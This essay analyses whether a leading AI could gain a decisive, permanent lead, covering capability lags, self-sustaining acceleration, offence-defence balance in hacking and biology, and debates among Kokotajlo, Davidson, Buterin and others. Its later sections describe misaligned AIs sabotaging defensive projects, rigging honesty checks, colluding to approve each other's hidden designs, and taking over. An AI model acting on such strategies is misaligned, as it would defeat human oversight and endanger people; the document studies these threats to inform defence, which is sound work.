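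Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Open-weight models lagged by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, between January and May 2026. The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put it at six to seven months for hacking in October 2026 and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning in September. AISI measured a gap of four to seven months in hacking after an open model came out in June, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. These figures come from different tests, so they don't clearly show whether open models are catching up.

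How much these lags matter depends on the pace of progress, which has risen. Epoch AI reported that the best score on the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. METR tracks the length of tasks that an AI can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Growth in this length also sped up in late 2024. In January 2026 METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while Anthropic later put the doubling time at roughly four months. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, a length the strongest models have already reached.

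An AI that can do tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as powerful, so it helps to measure a lead by how much more training compute a follower would need to catch up. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use Epoch's data to estimate how scores rise with training compute. A model gains about 6.5 points when its compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. At 15 points a year, the combined effect of chips and algorithms grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months. A follower could then catch up by training with 1.4 times as much compute if it were seven weeks behind, 2.2 times as much if it were four months behind, and 3.8 times as much if it were seven months behind.

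These are large but ordinary commercial gaps. A rich company could close the smaller ones by spending more, and a coalition could probably overcome any of them. A leader would have to grow very differently from how leaders grow today to get so far ahead that its rivals couldn't catch up.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

AI companies have published several signs that it is, which Cunningham and colleagues collect:

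- Anthropic's researchers estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive.
- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, compared with 50 percent for Claude models from 2025.
- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

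None of these figures measures how much sooner the next model arrives. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and a 100-fold rise is hard to interpret without the starting point. Outside evidence also suggests a speedup, but a more modest one. Epoch AI reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex project merged very demanding pieces of code on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2 percent a year before. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving at about 1.9 times the earlier rate is more relevant here because it concerns the models themselves.

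After a single jump to a faster pace, growth would still be steady. The dangerous kind of growth, which Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, would keep speeding up even if a company stopped adding chips and staff. Fully automated research would not guarantee it, because the difficulty of making discoveries might grow faster than the AIs' ability to make them.

Their condition for it is that the product of three numbers is greater than one:

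1. The percentage by which algorithms become more efficient when research effort grows by 1 percent.
2. The percentage by which research effort grows when AI becomes 1 percent more capable.
3. The percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1 percent more efficient.

A product below one gives diminishing returns, a product of exactly one gives steady doubling, and a product above one gives accelerating growth.

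Doubling the efficiency of a company's algorithms adds about 4.5 points to its model's score. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year, so they assume that doubling the effort doubles the efficiency. For each improvement to lead to another equally large one, the extra 4.5 points must therefore double the company's research effort, which requires each point to make research about 15 percent more productive.

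They estimate the real figure is about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than a Claude model from February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. A fourfold gain over those 16 points is 9 percent per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of algorithms increases research effort by only about half, and the process fizzles out. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the same 16 points.

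The true figure for that period is probably below 9 percent, because staff likely overstated the gain and research also needs chips, which AI assistance does not supply. But the figure is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think it has been rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. One estimate in their paper has algorithmic efficiency growing tenfold a year. If this is right and research effort has only tripled, the threshold falls to about 7 percent, and the estimate of 9 percent is already above it. Research effort may also have grown faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. Self-sustaining acceleration has probably not begun, but the margin is too small and uncertain to be very reassuring.

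### What could hold acceleration back

Researchers have to test their ideas, and this takes chips. In 2024 only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research compute went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. An AI that has ideas ten times as fast will soon be waiting for results. Good data might also run short, and AIs might remain poor at judging which questions are worth pursuing. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that AIs that repeatedly played a complicated board game in a test showed little sign of learning from their earlier attempts.

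Acceleration might also begin and then stop, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training consists of two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step ten times as efficient cuts the total compute from 100 units to 55, so training becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Even if that step took no compute, training would be only twice as efficient. A growth spurt might still give one company a decisive lead if it lasted long enough.

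They expect acceleration to come first in tasks where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as programming and mathematics. The economy as a whole might change much less. But breaking into computers also gives quick feedback, and an AI that excelled at it could disable its rivals without being much better at anything else.

Revenue can strengthen the process, because a better model earns more money to buy chips for the next one. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought has studied these loops with several economists, and Cunningham and colleagues build on their work. Earlier, Davidson and Daniel Eth looked at whether better software alone could bring about an intelligence explosion. The historical record suggests that better algorithms alone don't make further discoveries easy enough to cause an explosion, so AIs would have to do much of the research. Loops that run through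 revenue and chips are slower, but they could matter more for the balance of power because the leader may earn the most money and buy the most chips.

Forecasts of AI progress vary widely. In August 2025, METR asked experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, whether growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 percent chance and the median superforecaster 8 percent. In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that by the end of 2028 an AI could build its own successor without human help. Clark's forecast is compatible with the METR survey, since an AI could build a successor without speeding up progress enough to triple that growth.

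### Is a six-month lead too much?

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on *AI 2027*, thinks one AI probably can pull far enough ahead. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025), which discusses Buterin's reply to that scenario, he accepts that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare in time for any particular kind of attack. But if the rival's superintelligence were six months behind, he fears that the leading one would think of an attack the rival had not foreseen, or would sabotage its preparations.

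He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, even during an intelligence explosion. At least one of them would also need an aligned AI, but he expects the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months. If he is right, an aligned AI will usually be too far behind the frontier.

Kokotajlo also expects the leader to get rid of competitors before any open conflict. It could merge with them, win their customers with better products or use political influence against them. The others might not unite against it, because buying a company doesn't look much like an attack. Removing competitors in these ways would increase the leader's share of resources much faster than its own growth could.

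Davidson replied that a six-month delay "seems fine", because a takeover and the physical infrastructure it requires would both take several years. He concluded that if a company six months behind can still protect the world, it may be enough for one company to solve alignment, and that this is a reason to oppose merging all AI development into a single project.

The dispute is largely about whether the leading AI must build things before it can win. Six months is far less than it takes to build factories and robot armies, but it is a long time for an AI that could win by hacking, persuasion and control of its own company. Kokotajlo also thinks that automated factories would multiply quickly once superintelligent AIs ran them. Evidence on this is thin. *The Epoch Brief* summarises an essay in which Jean-Stanislas Denain and Anson Ho complain that people who predict rapid advances such as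 nanotechnology rarely analyse how hard these things are to build. That is a reason to doubt that factories would multiply quickly, but it doesn't show that the process would take years.

Davidson's argument is therefore persuasive for a takeover by armed force but much less persuasive for one that begins inside computers. Kokotajlo's three-month gap may not be short enough either. Under the formula for accelerating growth, one month before T, a company three months behind is a quarter as capable as the leader, and one six months behind is a seventh as capable.

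### A race between attack and defence

A draft by two philosophers, *The Polarity Problem*, makes this kind of disagreement more precise. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine two power-seeking AIs, one of which gets started later. The leader wants to disable its rival permanently, and the rival can prevent this by completing a defence first. The leader wins if its attack time is shorter than the lag plus the rival's defence time:

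attack time < lag + defence time

If an attack takes less time than a defence, the leader wins even if the rival is only a day behind. If the lag is longer than the attack time, the leader wins even against an instant defence, because the attack is over before the rival can plan or carry out a defence.

Some invented numbers show how this applies to Kokotajlo and Davidson.

| Attack time | Lag | Defence time | Outcome |
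|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | 1 month | The leader wins |
| 24 months | 6 months | 12 months | The rival is ready in time |
| 24 months | 6 months | 20 months | The leader wins |
| 24 months | 3 months | 20 months | The rival is ready in time |

Slow construction helps the rival only if its defence takes less time to build than the leader's attack, and the time saved is greater than the lag. If both sides need factories, both have to wait for them, and the leader starts first. The last two rows show why the difference between three and six months could matter even when an attack takes two years.

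Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively argue that attack times will be shorter than both defence times and lags, which would favour the leader. But the leader's chance of winning depends heavily on the values chosen. In their model, the leader is almost certain to win with an average lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days. With an average lag of 15 days, an attack time of 30 days and the same defence time, its chance is about 0.3 percent.

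More rivals make it harder for the leading AI to win, because it has to divide its efforts among them and beat each one before that rival is ready. An AI that doesn't know whether it is ahead has more reason to defend itself than to attack, since a stronger AI might strike while it prepares its attack. Secrecy about unreleased models could therefore discourage an attack, but it also hides a growing lead from defenders.

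The simple model includes only the time between the leader and its rival, and leaves out how much stronger a final burst of progress can make the leader. In Bostrom's example, a project takes nine months to get from human-level AI to the point where the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would become superintelligent three months before its rival reached even the nine-month point. Bostrom thinks this would give it a decisive strategic advantage.

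Bostrom's view seems more realistic if a more capable AI can plan and carry out its attack faster. Accelerating growth would then shorten the attack time while the lag stayed the same. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein leave open whether relative strength should be part of the calculation. They assume that the AIs cannot make deals, because the leader could later break its promise. They also assume that an attack either succeeds completely or fails, but a real defender might survive a first attack with damage and recover.

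### Signs that a lead is becoming permanent

The gap between public models is the easiest measure to track, but it is one of the least informative. Several other measures would give better warning that one AI is pulling ahead.

Auditors would need to know how fast the leader's compute, revenue and research output are growing compared with everyone else's. A leader with 30 percent of the total that grows no faster than its rivals is much less worrying than one with 20 percent that grows twice as fast as they do. Once a leader has more than half and is still growing faster, the others cannot catch up unless something interrupts its growth.

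Cunningham and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, and how fast their algorithms are improving. The best way to measure how much a better model raises research productivity would be for a company to give it to only some of its researchers and compare their progress with that of the rest. If each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by 15 percent or more, and kept doing so with successive models, growth could accelerate without more chips or staff.

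Evaluators inside several companies could measure the gap between the companies' best internal models by comparing them before release. If a follower that used to take three months to match the leader's internal model now takes five, the leader is doing something the follower cannot copy.

If AI-run factories could double their output in months, Davidson's years of delay would disappear. But better AI would be far less alarming if every new factory still took years to build.

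Under steady growth, every doubling of capability takes the same time, but under the accelerating formula, each takes half as long as the one before. If the first takes eight months, the next two take four months and two months. Two successive halvings would be strong evidence of acceleration, but by then 14 of the 16 months before T would have passed. Evaluators who reported quarterly might publish their warning too late to act on.

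## Can defenders with weaker AI hold off a stronger one?

If a warning comes too late, defenders may face an AI stronger than any of their own. They could still survive if attacking is much harder than defending, as when a small garrison in a castle held out for months against a large army. But some attacks succeed even against much stronger defenders. A single gunman can kill dozens of people before a city's police stop him.

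### The cost of attack and defence

One common measure of the offence-defence balance is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given defence, as Garfinkel and Dafoe explain in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). If a state needs $3 million of weapons to defeat every $1 million of defences, the balance is 3 to 1, and a defender with more than a third of the attacker's resources can hold out. Under the formula for accelerating growth above, an AI four months behind the leader would have more than a third of the leader's resources until two months before T. If the balance were 10 to 1, it could hold out until about two weeks before T.

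A balance of power fails if attack is much cheaper than defence. Suppose 100 AIs have equal resources, and $1 million of attack can defeat $100 million of defence. Any one of them could then defeat the other 99 together. The earlier coalition arithmetic would no longer apply, because it assumed that the side with more resources wins. One rogue AI would be enough to break the balance, however well the others behaved. An AI could cause destruction without gaining control, though. If it wrecked the world's power stations, it would also cut off its own electricity.

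The ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half a border is almost useless, because the attacker goes round it, as Germany went round France's Maginot Line in 1940. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much and protects far more than twice as well. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's simple models of land invasions and hacking, extra spending by both sides at first helps the attacker find gaps, and later helps the defender close the last of them.

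In their hacking model, a system has N unknown flaws. The attacker finds A of them at random, the defender finds and fixes D, and neither can find more than N. The attacker can use only the flaws that it found and the defender missed, which number A × (N − D)/N on average. The table applies this to a system with 100 flaws.

| Flaws the defender fixes | Usable flaws for an equally capable attacker | Usable flaws for an attacker twice as capable |
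|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
| 25 | 19 | 38 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

An attacker's greater ability matters a lot when the defender has fixed only half the flaws, but hardly at all once the defender has fixed nearly all of them. A thorough defender therefore doesn't have to match the attacker's ability, though even one remaining flaw may let the attacker in.

The model assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. If both use similar AI tools and tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better. But a much stronger AI might find flaws that a weaker one cannot recognise. If five of the 100 are of this kind, the defender can fix the other 95 and still be open to attack. Much of the disagreement about superintelligence is about whether such flaws exist in the systems that matter most.

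In some kinds of conflict, defenders can never block every attack. If 100 missiles each face one interceptor that works 90 percent of the time, about ten get through. With 1,000 on each side, about 100 do. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever fire enough interceptors to block every path, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defenders might be able to block every path with swarms of drones, and they leave attacks with pathogens to later research.

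### Inventions that nobody can defend against

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been one if anyone could have made a bomb from glass, metal and a battery.

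Bostrom hypothesizes that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, police cannot reliably stop people who are preparing a crime, no authority can reliably settle the most serious problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. He counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's people or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

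The damage from one attack matters as much as its difficulty. Suppose five semi-skilled people need a year to make a weapon. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If it is a pathogen that can kill billions after a single release, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably end within a few years. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million (over 8,000 people worldwide) would be willing to cause mass destruction and that no threat would deter them. Altman expects the good majority to contain the bad minority, but with such a pathogen the majority would have no chance to respond.

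Bostrom would like inventors to develop protective technologies before the dangerous ones they protect against, but this is no lasting solution if protection remains much harder than destruction. As general remedies, he considers extremely effective policing and strong global governance. He imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour. It would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. Bostrom deliberately leaves most of the objections aside, including that whoever ran this system would be close to forming a singleton.

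Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, would rather "armor the sheep" than hunt down the wolves, because he fears that a powerful AI could take over a central surveillance system and use it to attack. He also sees a political benefit in strong defences. In the interview *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he argued that island powers tend to value freedom and trade, while life on the open Mongolian steppe taught people to conquer or be conquered. The generalisation is loose, since Britain was safe on its island but still conquered a large empire.

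Kokotajlo also prefers armour when feasible. But societies deal with murder by catching murderers, because they cannot protect everyone from every attack. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and thinks the most powerful AIs must be aligned at all times, even if some weaker ones are not.

### Stopping an engineered disease

In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, a misaligned AI called Consensus-1 secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases in 2030, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the survivors. Buterin objects that the scenario gives Consensus-1 enormous powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the countryside with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to put filters and sensors in buildings.

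He estimates that cleaner air could reduce the transmission of airborne diseases fourfold. Instant tests that let infected people know to isolate might reduce it threefold, and modestly strengthening the immune system might reduce it by a factor of 1.5. Multiplying these gives an 18-fold reduction, within his overall range of 10 to 20. He offers the factors as rough illustrations and doesn't cite measurements for them.

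A disease stops spreading when each infected person infects fewer than one other on average. Epidemiologists usually estimate that someone with measles would infect 12 to 18 people if nobody were immune. An 18-fold reduction would cut this to one or less, so Buterin is right that it would be about enough. With a tenfold reduction, measles would keep spreading, because each case would still cause 1.2 to 1.8 more.

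The multiplication also assumes that each measure removes the same fraction of the transmission left by the others. An attacker could choose a disease that the tests miss, which would eliminate the threefold factor and leave only a sixfold reduction. Adoption matters even more, and the table assumes that all three measures work fully in some places and that people elsewhere have none of them.

| Share of transmission in protected places | Overall reduction | New infections per case, if originally 3 | New infections per case, if originally 15 |
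|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 18-fold | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 95% | 9.7-fold | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4.1-fold | 0.7 | 3.7 |
| 50% | 1.9-fold | 1.6 | 7.9 |

Partial adoption would stop many diseases, but not the most contagious ones. An AI that infected many people directly would also need less transmission. If each case caused an average of 0.8 more, a million initial infections would still lead to about five million in total, which would be a terrible attack but far from the end of humanity.

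Buterin also expects continuous genetic sequencing of environmental samples to reveal new viruses before they reach everyone. He accepts that a biological war with an AI would still be extremely dangerous, and his estimate leaves out tiny killer drones and mirror life (organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules). But he thinks a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already had a powerful position to lose. Such deterrence seems plausible if somebody could punish the AI afterwards, but much less plausible if the AI already controlled most of the world's armed forces.

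### Securing computers and minds

Buterin expects computer security to eventually favour the defender. Software companies could use AI to find every serious flaw before releasing a program, or to prove mathematically that the program does what its designers intended. He admits that an attacker who alone had a superhuman flaw-finder would do well at first. Garfinkel and Dafoe found the same pattern. Buterin supports his prediction with a trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but he took the trend from an AI-generated survey, which is weak evidence.

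He expects ordinary software to keep having flaws, because companies will prefer new features to perfect security and people often struggle to specify what they want a program to do. He thinks defenders can avoid these problems in the small systems that keep people alive. The hardware in those systems would need the same care, since a perfect program is little use on a chip that someone has tampered with. Many hospitals and power companies depend on old equipment, so replacing it may take much longer than finding its flaws.

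The third danger is that an AI might persuade people not to defend themselves. Buterin wants people to get information from many separate sources and to have AI on their own devices that serves their interests. A person facing a superhuman persuader would then have help from an AI only slightly less capable. Taiwan's Message Checker app, which scans messages on the user's phone, is an early example of such on-device AI. Since universal adoption would take too long, he suggests starting with the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

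Kokotajlo asks where defenders would get this help. In *AI 2027*, no rival of the leading American company, OpenBrain, has an AI that is both trustworthy and nearly as capable. Its Chinese competitor's AI is misaligned too, and American leaders wouldn't trust it anyway. Even a nearly equal AI may not be enough to detect manipulation, because the persuader can choose true facts and leave out others, and the user still has to decide which AI to believe.

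### Who would supply the defences?

Buterin says that his defences depend on three preconditions:

1. Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, including protection against diseases and drones, and the leading AI does not control them all.
2. The leading AI cannot hack and disable all the defences of other countries or cities at once.
3. No single AI controls information so completely that people lose the will to defend themselves.

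Kokotajlo thinks the first of the three defences could go either way, depending on whether governments all buy their security systems from one company or develop some locally. He accepts that the three together might prevent a sudden, total victory, but not defeat in a longer war. France could have a power grid that nobody can hack and still lose to an army of robots built in the United States and China. Lukas Finnveden, another participant in the discussion, replied that even the American armed forces might use AIs from several companies. Kokotajlo doubts that the armed forces would accept the delay this would involve, because the government in his scenario already trusts OpenBrain's AI and is racing China.

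A more basic objection, from the AI researcher Abram Demski, is that the best AIs in *AI 2027* have joined the same coalition and would also develop the vaccines, filters and secure software. If one of these defenses threatened their plans, they could fail to produce it or produce a poor version. Adding more companies might not help, Demski argued, because they would train their AIs with similar methods and data.

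Buterin took no part in the discussion, but Davidson answered some of the objections. He suggested that OpenBrain could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and have human experts make their own list. If the experts had an excellent idea the AI had missed, this would be some evidence of sabotage, and the company could train the AI not to do it again. Kokotajlo replied that people rarely agree on such evidence. The AI could fund many impressive defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it, and its choices would look like an ordinary difference of opinion. Finnveden thought the test would have a substantial effect if everyone at the company supported defensive work and used it. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if they also distrusted the AI, but he had imagined a company whose leaders trusted it.

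The proposed test would catch an AI that withheld something experts already understood, but it would do little about one that withheld a discovery no person was close to making. Somewhat older AIs that people had studied for longer would be a safer source of defences, if they were good enough for the work.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, commented without having read Buterin's essay. He asked why, before chatbots began encouraging delusions, nobody had built an AI to talk people out of them. He added that societies often fail to prepare even after a disaster. His example was Covid-19, which did not lead governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, let alone to invest heavily in defences.

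Computer security now offers a partial counterexample to Yudkowsky's point, since Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders without first releasing it to everyone. Software makers have a strong reason to use such access because they benefit from fixing their own products. Nobody has a similar commercial reason to clean the air in every school and bus, so his point is stronger for disease.

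Demski also thinks that a superintelligence would probably find a better attack than any people can plan for. General protections reduce this risk somewhat. A good air filter stops particles whether or not anyone has seen the virus before, and a disconnected machine is safe from many kinds of hacking. But a commenter called Viliam pointed out that the AI could spend years making preparation unfashionable, list everyone who had a filter, and then attack in several ways at once.

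Kokotajlo thinks a real takeover would probably be messier than the one in *AI 2027*, and that longer timelines would give defenders a better chance. He invited Buterin to write an alternative scenario showing who builds the defences and when, and predicted that the leading AI would start to undermine the builders before they had finished. Buterin has shown that a quick and complete victory is not inevitable, but he says less about who would supply the defences if the leading AIs were already misaligned and in charge of the research.

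### How much of a head start defenders get

AI is quickly getting better at cyberattacks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimates that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete by itself had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI's previous estimate, from November 2025, was eight months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

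According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of AISI's long simulated attacks. It finished a 32-step attack on a company network in six of ten attempts, and an attack on an industrial control system in three of ten. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so these results don't show how well the model would do against a company using AI to protect itself.

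Defenders can prepare while the strongest hacking models remain closed. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), AISI estimated how long open-weight models take to catch up. The best open model it tested, the Chinese GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In longer simulations, it matched a model from nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the second figure less reliable because it comes from only a few simulations. If the length of hacking tasks that models can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the leading closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open ones.

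The open models were also cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the two Claude models AISI used for comparison, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which was less capable. An attacker who can afford many attempts may not need a very reliable model.

AISI and its American counterpart later tested another Chinese open model, Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it averaged 17 steps in the company-network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. In another test, involving 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the American models gained full control through 20 and Kimi K3 through none. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards.

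The Decoder suggests that Kimi K3's developer may have trained it on Claude's answers, which would contain few examples of advanced hacking because Anthropic blocks those requests. If so, safeguards on closed models also help preserve the defenders' head start. But a developer could close the gap by training a model specifically to hack.

AISI's figures measure how much time defenders have to fix flaws before attackers can exploit them, but not whether they use it. Mozilla's report that each new Claude model left fewer and subtler flaws in Firefox is encouraging, but Mozilla has skilled engineers and can send updates directly to its users. Many other organisations install fixes slowly. If half the remaining vulnerable machines received an update every month, about 6 percent would still be vulnerable after four months. If updating half took three months instead of one, about 40 percent would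 still be vulnerable after four months and about 20 percent after seven.

Researchers could test whether early access works by checking, for each flaw, whether most users had installed a fix before a widely available model could exploit it. The attack on Hugging Face gives only a little evidence about defending with weaker AI. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models in its response, but OpenAI's agents had already broken in.

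### Why biology is different

AI has also improved at biology. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found in December 2025 that models outperformed experts with doctorates at answering open-ended questions, planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus as with the internet alone. Someone would still have to obtain the materials and do the laboratory work, whereas an AI can attack computers without a laboratory.

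Defenders face much greater physical obstacles in biology, however. Once a company has fixed a flaw in its software, it can copy the fix to millions of machines at almost no cost. Researchers who find a weakness in the human immune system have to develop a vaccine, test it, manufacture billions of doses and persuade people to take it. Deaths cannot be reversed, whereas a company can often restore its files from a backup. A pathogen also keeps spreading after its maker has been caught or switched off, so defeating the AI would not end the attack.

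Defenders have more time to respond to a disease, which usually takes days or weeks to pass through a population, than to a computer worm, which can cross the world in minutes. Air filters and protective masks also work against many unidentified pathogens, so defenders don't have to find every possible disease the way they must find every serious flaw in a program. Existing technology can do much of this, even without an AI as clever as the attacker's. But someone has to pay for the equipment and install it in millions of buildings before the attack begins.

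## Would many AIs check each other or act together?

Some defences, such as air filters, work no matter who built them, but most defences against a stronger AI depend on other AIs being willing to help. The coalition calculation above sorted AIs into those that resist the leader, stay neutral or join it, but it didn't cover how each would choose. AIs from rival companies might want quite different things and still agree that people are an obstacle.

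### Why AIs might act together

Yudkowsky makes the best-known argument that many AIs would act together in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. If 20 superintelligences with different goals shared the world with humanity, he thinks the obvious outcome is that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity". He argues that each could predict the others by reasoning about their code, so it would know which promises they would keep. People can't reason reliably about such code, so the AIs would leave them out of any agreement, even if none of the AIs was hostile to them.

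His example is an AI that checks another AI's work. Suppose one AI secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and its developers ask it to design tiny machines. A second AI, which secretly wants paperclips, checks the design for hidden dangers. The developers hope it will expose the first AI because the two want different things. But the first AI can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves the design. If the second AI can verify this commitment, it will approve, since half a universe of paperclips is far more than its developers would give it.

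Yudkowsky says that human-level AIs could not verify commitments in this way. Neither people nor AIs understand the weights of today's models well, and the best models are closed. But he also gives a simpler version, in which the designer hides a program for a new superintelligence in its design. This program would visibly divide the universe between the two AIs. The trick only requires a checker that understands the design much better than people do, which is why the developers wanted an AI checker.

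Lukas Finnveden made a more cautious version of the argument in the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply to Buterin. He thought that if there were several misaligned superintelligences and no aligned one, they would probably be willing and able to overthrow humanity and divide the spoils.

Both arguments rely on the distinction between different goals and opposite ones. The staple AI and the paperclip AI each prefer half the universe to being switched off or to a small chance of getting all of it. They would have a reason to cooperate unless each hated the other's success as much as it valued its own, and developers are unlikely to produce such a pair by accident.

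### Why a plot might fall apart

Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, thinks people can prevent AI systems from colluding by arranging them sensibly. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that collusion gets harder as the number of participants grows and as their knowledge, tasks and histories become more different. It also gets harder if they can barely communicate or if one defector can ruin the plan. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* develops a later version of the argument and describes how an organisation might use it. Several AIs compete to propose plans and others compete to find faults in them. People choose a plan, specialised agents carry out small parts of it, and separate systems monitor the results.

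To conspire, AIs need to remember whose favours to repay. If an AI starts every question afresh, it can't remember which critic overlooked its mistake yesterday, so the critic can't expect anything in return. Drexler points out that developers would want much of this setup anyway, since several independent critics also catch honest mistakes.

A conspirator might also do better by reporting the others. Suppose a plot succeeds only if every AI involved stays silent, and they then divide everything equally. An AI that reports the plot gets a reward from the humans, while those that stayed silent get nothing. If there are n AIs and each of the others has an independent chance s of staying silent, an AI that stays silent has an expected share of sⁿ⁻¹/n. An AI that cares only about its expected share should report if the reward is larger. The table gives the value of s at which reporting and staying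 silent are equally good.

| AIs in the plot | Share for each | Trust needed if reporting earns 1% of everything | Trust needed if reporting earns 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 20% |
| 3 | 33% | 17% | 55% |
| 5 | 20% | 47% | 84% |
| 10 | 10% | 77% | 100% |
| 20 | 5% | 92% | Reporting always pays more |

Large plots are fragile because each AI gets a smaller share and more AIs could reveal the plot. But if three AIs are strong enough to take over by themselves, the row for three applies even in a world with thousands of others, as long as the others don't find out. If Yudkowsky is right that superintelligences could verify each other's intentions, their trust in each other would be close to 100 percent, and only a very large reward would tempt any of them to reveal the plot. People would probably offer much less than 10 percent of everything.

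*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests how such rewards might work. An AI would report another whose behavior would be very unlikely without collusion, and would receive a bounty if a person or an automated overseer confirmed the report. Without confirmation, an AI could invent plots to get its rivals switched off. The paper also proposes AIs that only watch the others and don't compete with them, and AIs that disturb a market or other setting to see whether suspicious coordination continues.

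An AI might also side with humans to get a bigger share. In the discussion of Kokotajlo's reply, the commenter GideonF imagined three misaligned superintelligences. One of them could split the future equally with the other two, or it could use humanity's resources to defeat them and keep, say, 80 percent. Siding with humans is better for it if its chance of winning with them is more than about 42 percent of its chance of winning with the other AIs.

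Thane Ruthenis replied that people could neither enforce such a deal nor tell whether it was genuine, and that the AI would betray them once it no longer needed them. If they asked it for tools to check its honesty, it would rig the tools. Even a mathematical proof would not help, because the AI could exploit errors in the software that checks the proof or in people's understanding of it. Finnveden also doubted that humanity would credibly offer so much.

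Ruthenis seems right about any bargain in which an AI first wins a war and then has to hand over humanity's share. Rewarding an AI for reporting a plot early is more promising. People still control the computers at that point, so the AI has to trust them to deliver the reward, and people only have to find out whether the plot is real. This works as long as people can understand the evidence and shut the conspirators down.

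A different limitation of Drexler's proposal is that somebody has to set the systems up. A company can do this with the AIs on its own computers, but nobody can do it for the whole world, where agents can contact each other over the internet.

### If the AIs share the same flaw

People would be much safer if at least one of the strong AIs were aligned, because it could expose a plot without being rewarded for it. Having more AIs seems to make this likely. If each of five AIs has a 50 percent chance of being aligned, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are misaligned is 0.5⁵, or about 3 percent, which leaves a 97 percent chance that at least one is aligned.

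But suppose all five companies use the same training method, and it either works for all of them or fails for all of them. The probability that at least one AI is aligned is then only 50 percent, the same as with a single AI.

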